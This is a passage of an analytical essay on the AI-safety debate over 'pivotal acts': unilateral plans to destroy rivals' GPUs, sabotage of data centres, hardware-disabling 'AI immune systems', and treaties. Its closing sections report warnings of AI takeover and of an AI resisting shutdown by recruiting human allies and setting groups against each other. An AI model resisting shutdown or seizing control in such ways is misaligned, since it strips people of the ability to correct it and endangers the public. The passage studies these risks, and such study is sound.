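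The objection about ethics is much stronger against a sovereign than against a task AGI. A sovereign acts on its makers' theory of what is good for as long as it runs, so a mistake in the theory could last forever. A machine that builds a brain scanner needs far less philosophy. Dai partly agrees, but against the task AGI plan he would put less weight on ethics and more on the lack of any good task. He expects that if somebody burned all the GPUs, everyone would start building new ones the next day. He seems to know which act Yudkowsky has in mind but won't name, and thinks it has similar problems.

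His objections about power and consent apply to both plans, though not to a ban that governments adopt with public support. The objection about the race doesn't depend on the type of AI. Byrnes doubts that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI to anything, and thinks that if MIRI did speed up the race, it did so by drawing attention to superintelligence. People will therefore blame MIRI too much if they believe it pursued a sovereign until 2021, and too little if they believe it only ever published advice.

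Yudkowsky introduced the pivotal act to make people say exactly how they would use an early AGI to end the danger, because other proposals left that decision to the AI. A team planning a pivotal act has a specific task for an AI that it doesn't fully trust. Critics can also miss this and argue against a plan that nobody holds. In the comments on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, one critic called the pivotal act "borderline insanity" because they thought it needed a nearly omnipotent and infallible superintelligence. The critic imagined a laboratory whose staff don't know what their AI will do to stop its rivals and trust it to choose whatever is best. Habryka replied that this was "a pretty bad misunderstanding".

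Habryka was right about that, but the critic also objected that the act would force a decision on all of humanity, and this objection applies however capable the AI is. Knowing the plan in advance may even make the act look worse, because a laboratory that has chosen to destroy other people's computers is harder to excuse than one that hopes its AI will find a less destructive option.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch was more careful than most critics. He quoted Yudkowsky's passage about burning all GPUs and said he was "not entirely sure" whether it was meant to encourage AI developers to plan on burning other people's GPUs. He thought it could certainly be read that way, and he directed his counterargument at that reading. Yudkowsky has said that he isn't proposing to burn GPUs, so Critch's argument may not address what Yudkowsky meant, but it could still apply to any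 developer who takes the example as advice.

The confusion is worst when people discuss a ban. In another thread, a defender of pivotal acts said supporters often look for acts that need only a narrow superintelligence, such as an AI that designs nanotechnology. A critic replied that this hardly changed the argument. The critic said people can stop AI either by broad agreement or by having a minority overpower everyone else, and considered "pivotal act" a nice name for the second option. The critic added that an act the world agreed on would be "just regulation".

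For Habryka, by contrast, MIRI's campaign for an international ban is work on a pivotal act, and he says he works on pivotal acts himself "all day". The critic could support the same ban and still be alarmed to hear him say this. Barten's earlier post falls in between, since it treats a pivotal act by a state as an extreme and illegal form of regulation. Arbital's definition supports Habryka's usage, but people who have only heard about the melted GPUs can't know that he means a treaty. Bensinger's phrase "AI-enabled pivotal acts" excludes a ban that relies on inspectors, and adding "unilateral" would make clear that one group means to act without the others' consent.

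## Is it a mistake to plan for a pivotal act?

Andrew Critch objects mainly to the effects of planning a pivotal act, rather than to the act itself. In *Pivotal act intentions* (April 2022), he described a hypothetical institution that wants to get a safe AGI, or find an ally who has one, and use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He argued that even if the AGI never arrives, this plan will frighten other institutions, damage relations among the institution's staff, and speed up the race to build AGI.

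Critch's broad idea of force covers hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, and threatening them until they stop. It also covers flooding the media with AI-generated campaigns that get competitors shut down by legal means, because he objects to violations of public communication norms as well as of property. So his argument can apply to a team that never injures anybody or breaks anything, though it doesn't apply to a treaty that governments negotiate openly.

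### What the intention does before the act

The trouble starts with hiring, because the institution needs people who will accept being adversaries of the rest of the world. Critch expects such people to distrust their neighbours, who will then stop cooperating with them. As the team grows, its members no longer know each other well, and a new recruit who questions the plan starts to look like a possible defector. If the team gets a powerful technology, its members will want to use it before competitors can stop them or prepare a defence, so they may act rashly.

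In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch describes the problem from a chief executive's point of view. Developers who would break into other companies for the greater good might do the same to their employer, so the executive has to wonder whether one of them will leave with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against the company.

Staff also change jobs, so other AI companies will hear about the plan. People there may fear for their physical safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt people nearby. They will also conclude that whoever gets AGI first will decide how much control everyone else keeps and whose theory of alignment gets tried. Critch expects them to become more desperate and take more risks.

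All of this is a prediction, and Critch had no such institution to study. He had met at least a dozen people who sincerely thought AGI laboratories should shut down other laboratories by force, but he said the successful companies rejected the idea. One commenter doubted that the intention would affect the race much, because companies already had more than enough reasons to race. Companies have since raced hard without announcing any plan to destroy each other's chips, which partly supports the commenter, although a declared plan could still make the race worse.

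Another commenter thought the institution's initial attitude hardly mattered, because an aligned AGI would talk the staff out of a bad act or into a necessary one. That may be true once the AGI exists, but it doesn't help with Critch's problem, since rivals have to decide how to react years earlier and have no reason to trust an AGI they haven't seen.

### Would rivals race or attack?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, makes a related prediction about states: if one makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear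 doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in it.

If they are right, a bid for dominance provokes hostile action before it succeeds, as Critch predicted and as Christiano also expected in 2022. But their prediction differs from Critch's in two ways.

Critch expects frightened rivals to speed up, but if they sabotaged the leader, they would slow it down. If every power believed it would lose its data centres by rushing to build superintelligence, some might not try. The fear that Critch wants to avoid would then partly substitute for a treaty.

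The sabotage also wouldn't depend much on what a project's staff intended. A state that fears domination has to worry about any project able to dominate it, even if the staff have promised not to interfere with a rival's hardware. Giving up pivotal acts might make a company easier to work with, but it wouldn't protect the company from a foreign government that believed the company was about to build a superintelligence.

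Critch might not mind some version of this arrangement. He wanted humanity to develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation was building one unsafely. He preferred devices that disable electronics over explosives. But he opposed AGI developers planning to build and use these capabilities themselves.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is also a forecast, so it can't confirm Critch's. Its nuclear analogy is imperfect too. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage an AI project in time, so it must know how far along the project is. If progress inside a data centre suddenly sped up, foreign intelligence services might find out too late. Sabotage mainly threatens a group or state acting alone, since a treaty among the major powers would remove most of their reasons to attack each other's projects.

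### Is a joint act possible?

Critch agrees with MIRI that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after somebody builds a safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one eventually. But he denies that the first team must therefore attack the others. Long before the team has AGI, he argues, its company will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible, and the outsiders can help bring in regulation.

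Yudkowsky called Critch's idea of humanity developing its own emergency capability to destroy hardware "obviously impossible in real life". He suggested that, if Critch disagreed, he could start with something much easier, such as getting governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Critch answered that he might bet on Yudkowsky's side if he were watching from outside the universe, but that giving up on mainstream institutions wasn't productive. Someone else asked Critch to name just three of the many viable options for regulation he had mentioned.

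John Wentworth had also raised gain-of-function research, which the world still hadn't banned despite plenty of frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulating it. He thought AI would be harder, because people already know what a plague looks like and nobody stands to make a fortune from gain-of-function research.

One reply pointed out that dangerous viruses threaten individual people more than they threaten governments, whereas an AI company could convincingly demonstrate that it could overthrow the government. States try to preserve themselves, so such a demonstration might prompt them to act when a virus hadn't.

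Wentworth mainly objected that Critch had listed the downsides of planning a unilateral act without comparing them with the alternative. Wentworth thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even allowing for other people's reactions, and that this outweighed every other consideration. Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act as if it could happen without anything leading up to it, when nobody could build a project capable of it without first causing years of fear and panic.

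The answer depends heavily on the odds of surviving without any pivotal act, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a unilateral plan has a 1% chance of success, a joint plan has a 0.01% chance, and success guarantees survival. Suppose also that the hostility created by the unilateral plan cuts humanity's other chances of survival by a tenth.

| Chance of survival without a pivotal act | Chance with the unilateral plan | Chance with the joint plan |
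|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 20.0% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

In the first row, the unilateral plan lowers humanity's chance even though it is a hundred times as likely to succeed. In the second, it nearly doubles humanity's chance, which was already so low that the plan could do little harm to it. Wentworth's orders of magnitude therefore aren't enough to decide which plan is better. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky can accept nearly everything Critch says about fear and mistrust and still prefer the unilateral plan.

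About a year after the post, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his prediction, though not necessarily much. There was still no ban on research into more capable AI and he didn't expect one, but the world had moved slightly closer to one. His concession concerns the chance of joint action, not the merits of a unilateral act.

A commenter on *Pivotal act intentions* suggested treating the choice as a trade-off between political support and advanced technology. A lone genius with a perfectly obedient, godlike AI wouldn't need political support, and an emperor who ruled the world wouldn't need advanced technology. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and a team with less of one needs more of the other. This seems more useful than asking whether governments or engineers will solve the problem. But it doesn't help a team that has neither, and many of Critch's critics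 thought they were in that position. One of them wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that there's no use in calling something the UN's job if nobody can persuade the UN to care.

### Refusing to plan, but taking the chance

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, looked for a middle position. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was probably unwise. But he thought that a good team that unexpectedly found it could destroy all competing AI projects should perhaps do so. The discovery would mean that its rivals were probably close behind, that AI was advancing fast, and that existing regulation had failed, since it hadn't stopped the team itself.

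He didn't expect such a norm to speed up the race, because people who want to seize power will do so regardless. He thought it would affect only people who care about the future, and they should be equally happy for any other good team to get there first. Others doubted that being able to carry out a pivotal act means time is short. One pointed out that destroying rival projects might take only a month of searching for bugs in common software, which wouldn't show that AI was about to advance very fast.

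The norm is harder to separate from a plan than Alexander suggests. In his second post, Critch objects to institutions that are *willing* to carry out a pivotal act as well as to those that aim for one, and a rival can't easily tell which kind it faces. If everyone knows that a well-meaning laboratory would disable the others as soon as it could, the others have much the same reason to fear it as if it had published a plan.

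Alexander worried that a team might act without being sure its own AI was aligned. He thought ordinary cost-benefit reasoning could deal with this, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased. Even if each team is unbiased, having several teams makes a mistaken act more likely, because only one of them has to misjudge its AI. Suppose five teams reach the necessary ability with unsafe AIs, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its AI safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one team goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can act alone, the most overconfident person decides for everybody. The problem applies to acts by one group but not to a treaty, because a treaty is a joint decision.

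Alexander (2026) still wants a fallback of roughly this kind. In *Against SURA*, which argues against the policy "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), he prefers a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the leading safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead allows, use the time and their most advanced AIs for alignment research, and, just before the others catch up, release a superintelligence they hope is aligned. He calls this fallback dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that can't agree to stop.

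In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that this in practice means saying "we are the good guys" and racing ahead. He wrote that it has a gentler tone than openly seeking national dominance but is functionally the same plan. Buterin's objection is close to Critch's worry, although Alexander's fallback doesn't involve attacking anyone's hardware. Whether the fallback led to a forcible pivotal act would depend on what the new superintelligence did about the projects just behind it.

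### Pivotal processes

Critch published his second post in June 2022, twelve days after *AGI Ruin*. He objected only to trying to achieve the whole "pivot" through a single "act". He wrote that states and companies could instead bring about the same outcome piece by piece, which he called a pivotal process.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites, becomes much more secure and a network of devices can send out electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a process if many companies and states designed, built and installed the devices in their own territory. Critch thinks a process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once. He also thinks it is easier, since nobody has to staff a laboratory with people who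 think like villains or keep making others fear a coming seizure of power. He doesn't claim that humanity will manage to coordinate in this way.

Arbital's definition allows many actors, so a process that worked could be a pivotal act in the broad sense. Critch's two posts therefore conflict with the standard definition much less than they appear to.

Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the dictatorship that operated the emitters and monitored every computer on Earth, what it would do to countries that refused, and whether it would kill leaders who opposed it. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that these things are scary. A proposal can sound less frightening only because its author has left out the details, and nobody can tell whether Critch's really is less frightening until he fills them in.

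A commenter with a career in hardware and software systems tried to fill in some of the missing details. The pulse emitters would probably have to be something like missiles with small warheads, which raises the question of what to do if the suspected AI is in Russia or China. The monitoring computers would also have to read whatever traffic a rogue AI sent them. To limit the damage this could do, the commenter sketched a design in which many separate machines inspect traffic, each can send only fixed-format alerts to an isolated supervisor, and a person reviews every alert before anything fires. An attacker might still be able to choose the target by faking an alert.

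The larger problem was that nobody could say what evidence of a rogue AI would look like. Another participant said that a crude detector would shut down nearly everything if it reacted quickly and miss the AI if it reacted slowly. A precise detector would fall behind new kinds of AI unless people kept updating it, and then the AI could attack the people or software supplying the updates.

These objections count against this particular process. MIRI's proposed treaty, by contrast, involves finding large groups of chips, which are much easier to recognise than an AI's intentions. Yudkowsky's demand for details is still fair for any decisive improvement, including a treaty, because somebody also has to enforce an agreement among governments against those who refuse.

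Rob Bensinger was glad to see people discuss processes but didn't want them to shun the idea of pivotal acts. He argued that even if there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need one, making the subject shameful would leave everyone unprepared in that case, though it might help slightly in the other 90%. He also worried that extra steps and participants would hide the part of a plan that saves the world, and would slow down careful projects while careless ones carried on. He compared this to American regulators blocking new tests early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which prevented any harm from those tests but led to far more harm from the lack of testing.

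Bensinger estimated that if humanity is saved, there is about a 2–5% chance that a process will be what saves it. An opponent gave roughly the same figure for the kind of pivotal act people on LessWrong usually imagine. Bensinger proposed that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously. The offer was sensible, but it doesn't fully answer Critch, who thinks some of the harm comes from respectable people openly discussing an attack on their neighbours.

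### Is the concept itself misleading?

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people would reason better about AI risk if they dropped the term "pivotal act". In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, he objected that the term artificially separates decisive actions from ordinary ones and encourages people to look for heroic deeds. A SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and safely stopping the reactor, he argued, but engineers normally make reactors safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next.

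Kulveit argues that the concept replaces a messy problem with one that is tidier but harder. Once people have divided actions into pivotal and non-pivotal, they divide AIs into strong ones that can perform pivotal acts and weak ones that can't, then assume that a safety tool that works on weak AIs will fail on strong ones. He would rather ask which forces push developers towards safety and how to strengthen them. For example, developers might come to want some parts of alignment for commercial reasons, because aligned systems perform better, though he didn't claim that this would be enough.

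This objection, unlike Critch's, applies to any decisive improvement, including a treaty. Kulveit could support a treaty as one layer among many, but he would object to judging every other measure by whether it has the same effect as a treaty.

Bensinger answered that people can't use a general rule about complex systems to tell when a situation is an exception to it. AGI would be new, he argued, and need not follow the pattern of earlier events. He believed that AGI would destroy the world by default, and that humanity would reach a good future only if somebody deliberately changed its course. If so, people who relied on the general rule would die. He also thought that a specific plan looks harder than a vague one only because its difficulties are visible, while the vague plan's difficulties haven't been noticed yet.

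Kulveit protested that he had never said heroism makes no difference, only that most of the safety comes from elsewhere. He also allowed that a good outcome might take deliberate effort, but he found it implausible that every good path must include a sudden turn.

The reactor example supports both sides. If five independent layers each stop 90% of accidents, only one accident in 100,000 gets through all five. But five layers are hardly better than one if a single cause can defeat them all, and an AI that understands all the defences might be such a cause. Reactors also have an emergency shutdown that stops the chain reaction within seconds. Engineers prepare this decisive action in advance as one layer of defence, so people who rely on layered safety might still want to be able to carry out a pivotal act. Reactor operators want their reactors to be safe, whereas the projects that worry Bensinger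 belong to people who don't want anyone to stop them.

A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gave an example of what the concept seems to leave out, a measure with an 80% chance of making 20% of AI developers take safety seriously each year. Suppose it works, and each year persuades a fifth of the developers who are still careless. After five years, about 67% of those who were careless at the start would take safety seriously. That would be a huge improvement if the danger falls with the number of careless developers, but the remaining third may still be enough to destroy the world if a single careless developer can do it.

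### Can good AIs gradually keep the world safe?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, since many smaller contributions from aligned AIs could serve the same purpose. He thought looking for single acts gave people an unrealistic picture of what AI laboratories should do. He didn't expect governments to respond well by default. He listed a ban on powerful AI as a difficult policy problem, and said the response to COVID-19 had made him less confident that humanity would rise to a new challenge. He still preferred ordinary politics to a seizure of control by one group. So his objection applies to unilateral acts and to the idea that AI has to supply one decisive improvement, but not to treaties.

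A reader of Critch's first post described how gradual protection might work. The leading project could use its safe AI to make vaccines against new viruses, help countries reach agreements, and shut down other AIs only if they tried to harm people. It could also keep growing to stay stronger than any attacker. The reader acknowledged a weakness in this argument, which is that careful projects may lose their lead because safety takes time.

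Suppose a careful project's AI doubles in ability every four months, while a careless rival's AI starts from the same level six months later and doubles every three months. The rival catches up two years after the careful project began. Until then, the careful project can protect the world only if its lead is large enough to offset any advantage attackers have over defenders.

Steven Byrnes doubted that it would be. His other reason for pessimism in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* is that people wouldn't trust good AGIs enough to let them act. That can apply even when those AGIs are stronger. If a company's AI detected a dangerous AI spreading through hospital computers in another country, and the only quick way to stop it was to break into those computers, the company's lawyers would probably say no. They might well be right to, since nobody could tell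 from the outside whether the company's AI was inventing an excuse.

Byrnes's argument restores much of the case for a decisive act, because a world that can't defend itself against dangerous AGIs has to stop people from building them. But it leaves open who should stop them. A treaty that governments could enforce would work as well as a unilateral act, and would avoid most of what Critch fears.

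By late 2026, Christiano was calling for a halt of sorts, though not for a pivotal act. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AIs would be in control, and that even the president of the United States could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year if nobody slowed down.

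Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. Fixing this would take months, possibly a year. If the companies wait to fix it until their AIs become dangerous, slowing down may only give the lead to whoever has stolen their methods. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself, and he admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed to it.

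A pause of several months would rarely be pivotal under Arbital's definition, but it fits Christiano's older view fairly well, as a modest step that keeps other steps possible. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016.

Gradual protection depends heavily on timing, though, because Christiano's case for it relied on AIs speeding up alignment research well before they became dangerous. He still hopes, in Patel's summary, that AIs will work out how to control superintelligence while AI research is accelerating, but he doesn't give any current approach better than even odds. If that acceleration lasts only months, many small contributions will have little time to add up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, has seen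 no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it were built in 2027. That counts against unilateral acts as much as gradual protection, since a team would have to align its AI in the same few months.

Christiano also gave a reason why even a legitimate government might fail if it waited too long. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and play opposing groups off against each other. Ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing a dangerous AI or a government or company abusing its power. This would be a problem for any decisive shutdown, whether a secret team or a treaty organisation ordered it. Governments would have a better chance if they settled who could order a shutdown, and on what evidence, before any AI could confuse the public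 about it.
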